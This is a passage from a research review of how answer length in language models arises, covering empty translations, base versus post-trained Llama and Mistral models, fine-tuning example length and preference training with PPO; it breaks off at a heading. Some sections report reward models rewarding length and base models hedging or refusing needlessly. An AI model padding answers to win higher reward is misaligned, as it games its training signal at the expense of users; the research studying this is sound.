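When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the modes were still only 30% to 50% as long as the source. They concluded that the model itself had an inherent bias towards short translations, which a minimum length couldn't fix. This result is consistent with Yoshida's argument, because a translation that breaks off early is another bad output with few variants. But that argument doesn't rule out a fault in the model as well.

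Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, found direct evidence that training methods contribute. They removed every pair with an empty side from their German–English data, but with a beam of 512, 52.5% of the system's translations were still empty. One cause was label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model to keep a little probability on wrong tokens. This lowers a translation's probability at every token, so the reduction adds up over a long translation. Without label smoothing, 43.0% were still empty, so it was only a small part of the problem.

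Another cause was the use of one end token for sentences of every length. A model that has learned to produce this token after 10 or 20 words also gives it some probability before the first word. Shi and colleagues replaced it with 512 different end tokens, one for each length, and the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) reports that systems that could give a token a probability of exactly zero were much less likely to give the empty translation a higher probability than the beam search output.

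Yoshida replies that removing empty translations doesn't remove all the noise. Europarl also contains badly truncated translations, such as a German clause whose entire English translation is "And". A model trained on these could reasonably give an empty translation some probability. Separate end tokens would make it harder to generalize from truncated translations to empty ones, which fits the result. However, Yoshida accepts that model error explains another case, in which GPT-2 was fine-tuned to finish five-sentence stories. The model's most probable ending was empty for 28.7% of the stories, although the training stories were clean. Fine-tuning had probably not fully replaced what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end.

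Murray and Chiang proposed a more specific fault called label bias. A model that writes one token at a time can't go back and lower a probability it has already assigned. If it overestimates the probability of the end token at the first step, the empty translation keeps that probability, and a full translation has to remain more probable than the empty one through its last token. In their example, a sentence about British rowers, the correct translation was already less probable than the empty one by the third step. Eikema and Aziz objected that label bias in the strict sense affects systems that receive their input piece by piece, whereas an ordinary translation system has the whole sentence from the start. Such a system could still misjudge the probability of stopping, but that would be an ordinary estimation error.

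Eikema and Aziz instead argue against using the mode, because it holds so little of the total probability that it is essentially arbitrary. They argue that researchers should judge a model by its samples. Yoshida and colleagues agree that a bad mode doesn't prove a bad model, but their results suggest that the most probable outputs aren't arbitrary. When they searched for the most probable translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant if the length left enough room. For a Chinese headline about a bombing, the empty translation was about five times as probable as the most probable 12-token one, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." But that sentence was more probable than any translation of 6, 8 or 10 tokens, so shorter translations weren't always more probable, even in this system.

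These explanations can all be partly right. Nobody has measured how much of LLaMA's 1.1 in 10,000 reflects texts that end at once and how much is error. The figure is too small to have much effect on the average length of its answers.

A search for similar studies of models from 2025 or 2026 found none. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) still relies on papers from 2017 to 2020 to describe empty and repetitive outputs. The argument about noise applies to models of any size, but the percentages for LLaMA, Alpaca and Guanaco may not hold for current models. Answers from newer assistants may also be less varied, which would make empty modes rarer. When Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a sonnet about language processing 20 times in July 2023, 18 began with "Upon".

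## Comparing base models with their post-trained versions

Researchers can test whether post-training lengthens typical answers by comparing answers sampled from a base model and from its post-trained version. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) does this with Meta's Llama 2 models. The paper mainly examines why post-trained models give less varied answers, but its results also show a large change in length.

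### One long answer in place of several short ones

Lake and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had post-trained with SFT and RLHF. They asked each model 434 short questions on disputed subjects, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended questions, such as who is the greatest woman in history. Each model answered every question five times. The researchers measured the similarity between two answers to the same question by reducing each answer to its set of distinct word stems, leaving out very common words. They divided the number of stems the answers shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them.

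| Model | Length, disputed questions | Similarity | Length, open-ended questions | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 37 | 0.17 | 149 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 base, with example answers in the prompt | 203 | 0.23 | 261 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 412 | 0.36 | 552 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 0.45 | 355 | 0.36 |

The paper doesn't give a unit for these lengths, but the ratios don't depend on it. Llama 2 Chat's answers were 11 times as long as the base model's on the disputed questions and 3.7 times as long on the open-ended ones. They were also much more similar to one another than the base model's answers were.

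The base model's answers were short, but most were poor. On the disputed questions, GPT-4 rated them 2.21 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.78 for Llama 2 Chat's. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is also post-trained, scored 4.37 with answers a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's, and it scored higher than that model for factual accuracy. So post-training can make answers useful without making them 412 units long.

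Greater similarity also doesn't depend on greater length. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the disputed questions were fairly short and the most similar of all. When Lake and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, the post-trained version's answers were only 1.7 times as long as the base model's, but similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.35, almost exactly as much as it had for Llama 2.

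Lake and colleagues argue that one long answer from a post-trained model covers what a base model spreads over several short ones. They had GPT-4 sort the answers to the disputed questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, and the side could change from one sample to the next. Llama 2 Chat usually presented both sides, and did so consistently. Post-training reduced what earlier work calls distributional pluralism, the variety across answers, and increased what it calls Overton pluralism, the range of reasonable views within one answer.

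The paper also checked whether Llama 2 Chat left out useful material that the base model included. GPT-4 judged how fully one chat answer covered each of five base-model answers. Base answers with a lot of uncovered content tended to be unhelpful. One, for example, was a block of data in JSON, a format meant for software.

This suggests that some of the extra length is useful content, since a user normally reads one answer rather than five. Whether it counts as verbosity depends on the request. For example, someone who wants an overview of a dispute needs to read both sides, but someone who wants a yes or no doesn't. The coverage test can't settle this because it only measures what the long answer contains.

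### Prompting a base model to write like an assistant

The second row of the table shows that a base model can write much longer answers without any change to its weights. That row uses URIAL, a prompt from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). The prompt is 671 words long and contains general instructions and three example questions with answers. Most of the example answers greet the user, list numbered points and end with a friendly summary.

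Lake and colleagues tried to bring the base model closer to Llama 2 Chat by using Llama 2 Chat's own answers as the examples. On the disputed questions, this raised the base model's average answer length from 203 to 272. Their most successful version also supplied summaries, including one of Llama 2 Chat's answer to the question being asked. This raised the average length to 314, closing about three-quarters of the original gap.

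With those summaries, the base model's answers to the open-ended questions had a similarity of 0.33 to Llama 2 Chat's, while Llama 2 Chat's answers had a similarity of 0.34 to each other. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. The base model's figures are for the closest of five attempts, though, while Llama 2 Chat's are averages over pairs of answers. The base model's average on the disputed questions was only 0.25. Lake and colleagues chose the closest attempt because they were asking whether a base model can write such answers at all. The results support the claim that it can, but they don't show that a prompted base model writes like an assistant every time.

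Lin and colleagues tested more prompts on a broader set of 1,000 requests and reported the average length of the answers in words.

| Model and prompt | Words |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, plain example answers | 87 |
| Llama 2 7B base, examples retrieved to match each request | 157 |
| Llama 2 7B base, no examples | 162 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL with three examples | 200 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 247 |
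| Mistral 7B base, URIAL with three examples | 186 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (post-trained) | 155 |

With URIAL, the Mistral base model wrote longer answers than its post-trained version. URIAL made the Llama 2 base model's answers longer, but a few plain examples made them about half as long as with no examples.

A prompt of a page or two gave the base model most of an assistant's style, and a few plain examples gave it a brief style. This supports the earlier point that long-winded and brief styles can both be short rules. Post-training therefore does not seem to have had to overcome a preference for short answers, since three examples could produce much of the same effect.

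### Where the two versions disagree

Lin and colleagues also compared base and post-trained models token by token. They had the post-trained model write an answer by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the post-trained model's next token. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three.

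The larger disagreements were mostly about style. They occurred at words such as "However" and "Thank", at tokens that begin a list, such as "Here" in "Here are some" or the numeral 1, and at the first part of "Remember", which led to a closing reminder of the main points. Disagreement was greatest in the first few tokens and shrank as the answer went on.

Post-training could make answers much longer by changing only these few tokens. Once an answer begins with "Here are some", both models will probably continue with a list, and once it reaches "Remember", both will probably write another sentence or two.

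The high agreement is partly a result of the method, though. The base model always had the post-trained model's text in its context, and a base model tends to continue in the style of its context. It might never have started such an answer on its own. The percentages also give every token equal weight, although an answer contains only one end token. Two models could agree on 99% of tokens and still write answers of very different lengths if they predicted the end token at different points.

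More recent work suggests that the length of a post-trained model's answer is set very early. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity inside several models after they had read a request but before they had written anything. In post-trained models, a linear formula could predict the length of the answer from this activity with an R² between 0.51 and 0.94, where 1 would be perfect prediction. In base models the R² was negative, so the formula did worse than guessing the average length every time.

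The researchers also added trivial restrictions to requests. When asked not to use commas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shortened one answer from 685 tokens to 297. Across three post-trained models, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims. When the models first wrote freely and then rewrote the answer under the restriction, the rewrites were 59% to 96% as long as the originals, so the models could write long answers under the restrictions. The restrictions had small and inconsistent effects on base models.

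The length of a post-trained model's answer thus seems to be tied to a familiar template, and a small obstacle to following that template can shorten the whole answer. This fits the idea that post-training gives models a uniform style. The contrast with base models is less certain, because the formula would also fail to predict the length of a base model's answers if they ended more or less at random.

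### Longer but more predictable

If post-trained answers follow a template, they should be easier to predict. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. A model that always had two equally likely options would have a branching factor of 2, and one that always had a single option would have a branching factor of 1. In general,

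B = e^(H/N)

where N is the number of tokens in the output and H is the entropy of the model's distribution over outputs, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is.

Yang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs per prompt from base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories. The post-trained models' branching factor was generally between a half and a fifth of the base models'. At the start of an output, the gap could be as large as 12 for the base model versus 1.2 for the post-trained one. The size of the gap depended heavily on the task and the sampling settings. In a test on science questions with more cautious sampling, the branching factor was 1.31 for the Llama 3 70B base model and 1.28 for its post-trained version.

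The gap in branching factor between base and post-trained models is already large at the first few tokens, where output length can't be the reason. Longer outputs might still have a lower average branching factor, because in both kinds of model it usually falls as each new token narrows down what can follow. When the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens with random ones, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again.

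Yang and colleagues also had the Llama 3 70B base model write answers, with a much smaller post-trained model supplying one word whenever the base model was unsure of the next token. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that a few stylistic words near the start account for much of the difference between base and post-trained models.

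For Llama 2, then, the post-trained answers are both longer and more predictable. A model that writes longer answers can have fewer plausible outputs, as an invented example shows. A base model with a branching factor of 4 that writes 100 tokens has about 4^100, or 10^60, plausible outputs. A post-trained model with a branching factor of 1.2 that writes 400 tokens has about 1.2^400, or 5 × 10^31. Picking out one of the base model's outputs takes 200 bits, while picking out one of the post-trained model's takes about 105, even though it is four times as long.

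If "simple" means "predictable", this removes the supposed conflict, because post-training makes the text simpler and longer at once.

### Predictability is not Kolmogorov complexity

The branching factor measures how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it, and this can differ greatly from the text's Kolmogorov complexity. A model that has memorised one string of 1,000 random digits and outputs it in reply to every prompt has a branching factor of exactly 1, because each next digit is certain. Yet no short program prints that string. A model that samples uniformly from all strings of 1,000 digits has a branching factor of 10 per digit, but if it happened to produce 1,000 zeros, that output would have very low Kolmogorov complexity.

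The two are related on average. For outputs y drawn from a distribution P that a program can compute, a standard result in information theory is that

H(P) ≤ average K(y) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + c

where K(P) is the Kolmogorov complexity of P itself and c is a constant. If P is simple, the average complexity of the outputs must be close to the entropy. But a language model is far from simple. Stored in the usual way, 7 billion weights take up 112 billion bits, while 400 tokens of English take up only about 16,000 bits as plain text. The upper limit therefore says almost nothing about how complex the answers are.

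If we are given the weights and the prompt, K(P) drops out and the average complexity of an answer is close to its entropy, so a lower branching factor means a shorter description for each token. Without the weights, a predictable answer could still be full of facts and varied wording that no compressor could shorten much.

Yang and colleagues also found that predictability differs from visible repetition. When they compared the branching factor with the proportion of distinct words and phrases in the samples, the correlation was strongly positive, strongly negative or absent, depending on the model and the task. Their results therefore don't show that post-trained text would compress better in a program like gzip.

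### Stopping and token limits

Base models often keep writing after they have answered a question. Lin and colleagues list typical failures such as repeating the question, inventing new questions and adding loosely related context. When a base model keeps writing until it reaches the researchers' length limit, that limit becomes its recorded length, which can hide any lengthening by post-training.

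Lake and colleagues cut every answer off at 768 tokens, which probably had little effect on their results for the disputed questions. The base model's answers there averaged 37 tokens, so at most about 6% of them can have reached the limit. Llama 2 Chat's answers to the open-ended questions averaged 552 tokens, so the limit may have cut some of them short. If so, the true difference is larger than the reported one.

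The prompt can also help a base model stop. Lin and colleagues used templates with markers for the beginning and end of an answer, so their figures partly reflect how well the base model responded to those markers. The studies also used different sampling settings. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, Lake and colleagues sampled but favoured probable tokens and penalised repetition, and Yang and colleagues sampled more freely. Any of these choices can change the chance of an early end token, so lengths from different studies aren't comparable.

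### Prompt format

Developers train post-trained models with a chat template, a fixed arrangement of markers that shows whose turn it is. Yang and colleagues used the template only for the post-trained models. This matches normal use, but the measured difference therefore combines the effects of the weights and the format.

Using a chat template can greatly change how a post-trained model answers. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, studied how small language models describe themselves. Without their chat templates, the post-trained models largely reverted to the way base models describe themselves. Removing the template had a stronger effect than any rewording of the questions. Šekrst didn't measure length, but it could depend on the template in the same way.

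Lake and colleagues prompted Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat in the same way, so a difference in format can't explain why one wrote 11 times as much as the other. However, any single format will suit one version better than the other. In Lin and colleagues' results for Llama 2, the length gap depended heavily on the base model's prompt. Llama 2 Chat's answers were 2.8 times as long as the base model's when the base model was prompted with plain examples, but only 1.2 times as long when it was prompted with URIAL.

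### Two models, two tasks

The two versions perform different tasks even when given the same prompt, because a base model continues documents rather than answering questions. A one-line answer is a good prediction if the prompt looks like part of a quiz, whereas several paragraphs may suit a prompt that looks like part of an advice column. The length of a base model's answer therefore reflects what kind of document the prompt resembles, and we can't treat it as the model's own preference about length.

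This makes it hard to apply the definition of verbosity to base models. A continuation that adds three more quiz questions is longer than the user needs, but it may be what the rest of the page would have contained. A base model's average output length is a useful starting point for measuring change, but it doesn't measure how long answers would be if post-training had no bias towards length.

### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

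Another problem with these comparisons is that the pretraining data of newer base models contains text written by chatbots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of web pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. The estimate is based on more than five million pages and corrects for the errors of AI-text detectors. Developers may also add such text on purpose. According to Šekrst, the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, includes assistant transcripts.

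A base model trained on this material may already write like an assistant when given a question. Comparing it with its post-trained version would then understate the effect of post-training, because the base model would already have learned some of that effect from earlier assistants' answers. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares older base models to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of radioactive contamination.

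The best evidence that this matters comes from refusals. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested the base models Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1 on 100 harmful requests. On average, they refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for their post-trained versions. LLaMA 1 also refused about half, even though it was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so refusing doesn't depend on being trained on ChatGPT's answers.

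The refusals did differ in style. Many from Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 resembled a chatbot's. LLaMA 1's were often short and blunt, while Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, gave long moral explanations. The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity that controlled refusal. The base and post-trained versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 shared this pattern, but the match between LLaMA 1 and Vicuna was much weaker. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed more in the older model.

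This is suggestive, but the study included only one model from before ChatGPT, LLaMA 1, which was also less capable. That could explain some of the bluntness. The researchers described the length of the refusals but did not measure it. A search found no similar comparison of answer length between base models from before and after ChatGPT.

The main results on length are less exposed to this problem than they might be, because Llama 2's base model had probably seen no text from ChatGPT. Kissane and colleagues date the end of its knowledge to September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Mistral's base model came out in 2023 and may have seen chatbot text. On Lake and colleagues' disputed questions, it wrote almost three times as much as Llama 2's, and post-training lengthened its answers much less. We'd expect this if Mistral had learned from chatbot text, but the two models differ in many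 other ways. Yang and colleagues found the smallest fall in branching factor in OLMo 2. They suggest that its post-training had less influence, but the assistant transcripts in its pretraining data could also have narrowed the gap between the base and post-trained models.

A model trained only on old text avoids this problem. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a family of models pretrained on English text from before 1931. The filtering wasn't perfect, but the data should contain essentially no chatbot answers. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned the models on material such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used preference training with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern assistant, as the judge. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles". This is an anecdote, with no measured lengths, but it suggests that preference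 training can produce the list-heavy style without chatbot answers in the pretraining data. Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same architecture on modern web text. Giving both models the same post-training and measuring answer length at each stage would show how much chatbot text in the pretraining data adds to it.

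## Supervised fine-tuning: what example answers teach about length

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage of post-training, so it is the earliest one that could make an assistant's answers long. Nothing in the training objective rewards length. The model learns when to stop from the end tokens in the example answers. Suppose it could learn only one stopping probability h, the same at every step. The value that best fits N example answers is

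h = N / (total number of tokens in the N answers)

which is one divided by their average length. Examples that average 20 tokens, for instance, give a stopping probability of 5%, and the model's answers then average 20 tokens too. A real model can also learn that some requests need longer answers than others. In the simplest case, though, SFT just copies the length of its examples.

### Training on answers without the requests

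In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the least training that would turn a base model into an assistant. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, on LIMA, a carefully selected set of 1,030 requests with answers. In one version, they trained the models on the answers alone. A judge model then compared these models' answers with those of models given ordinary SFT on the same data, using a win rate that corrects for length, where 50% would mean equal quality.

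Llama 2 trained on answers alone won 43.3% of comparisons, and OLMo won 43.7%. The untrained base models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

Training on answers alone can't teach a model which answer belongs to which request, but the base models could already largely match answers to requests. Llama 2's base version gave the right answer a higher probability than a good answer to a different request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after ordinary SFT. However, the base model didn't tend to write either kind of answer. Training on answers alone can teach it to write such answers and where to end them.

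The form of the examples doesn't always carry over to other requests. Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on a single task, such as writing poems or solving school maths problems. When asked about something else, these models mostly gave ordinary answers, although the maths model still ended its answers with four hash signs and a number. The maths model won 23.7% of comparisons against a model trained with ordinary SFT. But a model trained on chess games answered almost everything with a chess game. So a model that learns a length from one kind of request may or may not apply it to others.

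### An assistant from three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues then left out training altogether. They wrote a short program that adjusts the probabilities of Llama 2's base version at every step. The program gives each token w a score r(w), and the new probability of the token is proportional to

p(w) · e^(r(w))

where p(w) is the base model's probability. A score of 1 therefore multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and a score of −1 divides it by the same amount. Three rules determine the scores.

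The first rule makes the end token steadily more likely as the answer gets longer. After n tokens, its score is 15n/250, or 0.06n. This multiplies the token's weight by 20 after 50 tokens, about 400 after 100 and more than 160,000 after 200.

The program always picks the most probable token, so the answer stops when the end token overtakes its strongest rival. If we set the other rules aside, this happens when

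n > ln(p_rival / p_end) / 0.06

Suppose the most likely other token has a probability of 50%. If the end token has a probability of 1%, as it might after a finished sentence, it becomes the most likely token after about 65 tokens. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, this takes about 142 tokens. In the middle of a clause, where its probability might be one in a billion, it would take 334. The rule can therefore end an answer at a natural stopping place without containing any grammar, because the base model already gives the end token a higher probability there.

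The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It lowers the scores of symbols used to format the prompt, which the base model tends to repeat, and of words such as "I" and "should", which often led the model to refuse or hedge for no reason. It slightly raises the scores of the exclamation mark and of tokens that begin bullet points, headings and new lines.

The third rule discourages repetition by subtracting 1.5 from the score of every token already used. It also helps answers end, because it never lowers the end token's score. When the highest-scoring alternative to the end token is a word that has already appeared, the end token gets the top score 25 tokens sooner.

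| Version of Llama 2 7B | Win rate against ordinary SFT |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% |
| With all three rules | 24.4% |
| Without the end-token rule | 10.4% |
| Without the repetition rule | 14.3% |
| Without the changes to 15 tokens | 16.3% |

Removing the end-token rule did the most damage. With it, according to a comment in the published code, every answer ended before 250 tokens.

In this experiment, making a base model behave like an assistant meant making it stop sooner. In a blog post also called *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt explains that base models "tend to go on and on" because the end token doesn't become the most probable token early enough. This is consistent with the very short answers that Lake and colleagues got from a Llama 2 base model, because they sampled tokens at random, so an end token with a modest probability would sometimes come up.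 When the software always takes the most probable token, the answer ends only once the end token ranks first.

The rule's effect on length depends on a single number, 0.06. Halving it would double the stopping points in the example above, from 65 and 142 tokens to about 130 and 284. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules and their weights on a separate set of requests but don't report how other values affected length. Still, the arithmetic supports the earlier point that a rule for long answers can be as simple as one for short answers.

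This doesn't establish that training makes the same change. Hewitt's answer to whether fine-tuned models learn something like the three rules is "Probably not". The rules show only that some simple change is enough to produce recognisable assistant behaviour, and ordinary SFT still won about three-quarters of the comparisons. Some evidence also suggests that real assistants control length differently. The boost to the end token depends only on how much the model has written, whereas Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues could predict the length of a post-trained model's answer before it wrote anything. However, those models may have learned this after SFT.

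### Fine-tuning on the longest answers

A more direct test is to change the length of the examples. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three base models on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers in Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. For comparison, they also fine-tuned separately on the whole dataset, on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rated highest, and on LIMA. The table gives the average length, in characters, of the resulting models' answers to 805 test requests.

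| Training examples | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 586 | 450 | 556 |
| Alpaca's 1,000 highest-rated | 745 | 502 | 540 |
| Alpaca's 1,000 longest | 1,810 | 937 | 1,104 |
| LIMA | 1,360 | 1,197 | 1,097 |

The fairest comparison is between the longest and the highest-rated examples, since both sets have 1,000 examples from the same source and the researchers used the same training settings. Training on the longest examples made answers 1.9 to 2.4 times as long as training on the highest-rated ones did. The models also had the same architecture and pretraining, so the choice of examples must explain the difference.

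Some of the extra length may come from answers that continued until they hit the token limit. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit on Llama 2 7B's answers from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the average length rose from 1,810 to 2,290 characters. Only answers that had reached the old limit could have grown. If all of those continued to the new limit, at about four characters per token, they made up roughly 6% of answers, and the rest averaged about 1,400 characters, which is still nearly twice the average for the highest-rated examples.

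The models' answers did not lengthen in proportion to their training examples. LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as Alpaca's 1,000 longest, but none of the three base models wrote answers twice as long when trained on LIMA. The test requests were the same in each case, and many may not have called for very long answers. Length also differed between base models. Trained on the same long examples, Llama 2 7B wrote almost twice as much as Mistral, although Mistral's training also used smaller updates to the weights.

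The judges also considered the longer answers better. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on Alpaca's longest answers to the one trained on LIMA in 46.3% of comparisons and preferred the LIMA model in 28.3%. Human judges, whom the researchers had told to ignore length, preferred the model trained on the longest answers to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 judgements.

Zhao and colleagues checked in several ways that the judges weren't just rewarding length. In one test, they took two models, one trained on all of Alpaca and the other on its highest-rated examples, and blocked the end token until each answer reached 150 tokens. This made the answers about as long as those of a third model, trained on the longest examples, but it didn't give the two models anything worth adding. GPT-4 and a second judge model still preferred the third model's answers.

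In another test, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve the 1,000 long training answers. The win rate of Llama 2 7B against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, while the average length of its answers fell slightly, to 1,732 characters. In one model trained on the improved examples, answers became shorter after the first few passes through the data, while the win rate kept rising.

These results support using long examples from Alpaca, but they don't show that short examples are bad in general. A model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 shortest answers lost 97% of its comparisons with the model trained on the longest. However, the shortest answers would include some faulty examples where the answer is empty. Very short answers also often belong to requests that need only a word or two, which makes them different from concise answers to hard questions.

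### Training data that shortened answers

DatologyAI, a data-curation company, went in the other direction in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026). It trained pairs of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, at three sizes. The models in each pair had the same architecture, training recipe and amount of training, and differed only in their data. The baseline data was a public collection of about ten million images with requests and answers. For the curated version, the company removed duplicates and poor examples from this collection, changed the mix of tasks and added synthetic examples.

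| Model size | Mean answer, baseline (tokens) | Mean answer, curated (tokens) | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57.3 | 32.4 | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| 2B | 55.8 | 42.1 | 54.1% | 66.0% |
| 4B | 59.6 | 32.5 | 54.9% | 69.1% |

Across 20 benchmarks, the curated data shortened answers by 25% to 45% and raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. In a statistical comparison at equal answer length, the curated models were still 17.6 points more accurate, so the gain did not depend on shorter answers being easier to mark.

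The averages make the change in style look more general than it was. On most of the benchmarks, such as the multiple-choice ones, both kinds of model answered in a few tokens. The large difference was in image captions. On one captioning benchmark, the 2B model's captions shrank from 2,449 characters to 993. That drop on one of 20 benchmarks is enough to account for the whole fall in the 2B model's average.

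A judge model split each of those captions into separate factual claims and checked them against descriptions written by people. The average number of unsupported claims per caption fell from 2.45 in the baseline captions to 1.98 in the curated ones, and the share of supported claims rose from 81.5% to 83.3%. These figures imply roughly 13 checkable claims in a baseline caption and 12 in a curated one. The curated captions had 59% fewer characters but perhaps only a tenth fewer checkable claims, so most of the missing text seems to have been padding or looser wording.

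The accuracy gain is also uneven across benchmarks. The companion paper, *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), shows that more than half of the 2B model's gain came from four benchmarks that test how well a model locates objects in an image. The average gain on the other 16 was about 6 points.

This experiment is weaker evidence about example length than the one by Zhao and colleagues, because DatologyAI changed so much of the data at once. Example length is a plausible cause of the shorter answers, since the baseline collection included answers that other models had rewritten to be longer and to show their reasoning. But the change in the mix of tasks could also have contributed. DatologyAI calls this stage pretraining and says it did no SFT, though the stage closely resembles SFT because the examples were requests with answers and the language models inside the system had already been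 pretrained on text.

### Imitating length and preferring it

SFT can make answers longer or shorter depending on the examples, as we'd expect if the model imitates their length. Training that gave longer answers a higher score could keep pushing a model past the length of anything it had been shown, whereas SFT raises the loss if the model continues where an example stops. Zhao and colleagues found that much longer examples produced only somewhat longer answers, which gives no sign that SFT pushes answers past the length of the examples.

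A model can also learn several lengths at once. *ControlMed* (2025) fine-tuned a medical model on reasoning labelled as short, medium or long. A language model produced the shorter versions by cutting redundant steps from long ones. The fine-tuned model then adjusted the length of its reasoning to the user's label. Since the same weights produced both short and long reasoning, it makes little sense to say that this model preferred either.

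A model that imitates its examples can still learn to write answers whose length doesn't serve the user. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) reports that standard SFT is especially sensitive to the surface style of its data. With one set of reasoning examples, standard SFT produced the longest answers of the methods compared but was substantially less accurate than the others. With two other datasets, the fine-tuned models that wrote more were generally more accurate.

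The length of the example answers depends on which people or models wrote them and which ones developers kept, often based on another model's ratings. If the examples come from an assistant that preference training made long-winded, SFT will pass on the long-windedness even though its own objective is neutral about length. Later reinforcement learning can change the length again. If a model's answers grew longer during SFT, it became verbose at that stage, but the original cause may be the training of the model that wrote the examples.

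## Preference training on three datasets: how much of the gain was length

SFT mostly copies the length of its examples, but preference training sets no target length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from preference training came from length, then looked for the source of this effect. Their results bear directly on the idea that verbosity begins with a feature that is easy for reward models to learn.

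### Three datasets and one objective

Singhal and colleagues started from versions of Llama-7B that had already been through SFT, and trained a separate reward model on each of three datasets. The first, from *WebGPT* (2021), has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open questions. GPT-3 wrote the answers with the help of a web browser, and paid labellers compared them. The second, Stack, has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. The third, RLCD, has 40,000 comparisons and no human labels. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, and the worse one came from a prompt with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

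They then trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO has the model write answers y to requests x and adjusts the weights to raise the average of

R(x, y) − λ · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here R is the reward model's score, and π and π_SFT are the probabilities that the model being trained and the original SFT model assign to the answer. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has drifted from the SFT model. The coefficient λ sets how heavily this drift is penalized, and Singhal and colleagues used 0.04.

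This penalty does little to stop answers from growing. Suppose the SFT model would end its answer after a certain sentence half the time. If the trained model never stops there, whatever it writes next becomes twice as probable as before, which adds 0.04 × ln 2, or about 0.03, to the penalty. Passing five such places adds 0.14, whereas PPO raised the average reward on WebGPT by 0.82. The extra text adds no penalty if it is what the SFT model would have written had it gone on.

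Answers became longer on all three datasets, with DPO as well as with PPO.

| Average answer, in tokens | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After SFT and PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After SFT and DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |

The software cut answers off at about 256 tokens, so nearly every Stack answer must have hit the limit after PPO. WebGPT's average of 230 is also close to the limit, so the true increases in length may be larger than those measured.

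One WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent more than 100 words explaining magnetic separation and ruling out the other options. The second answer is better, but it is also much longer than a multiple-choice question needs, so a higher reward for it could reflect its quality or its length.

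### Comparing answers of equal length

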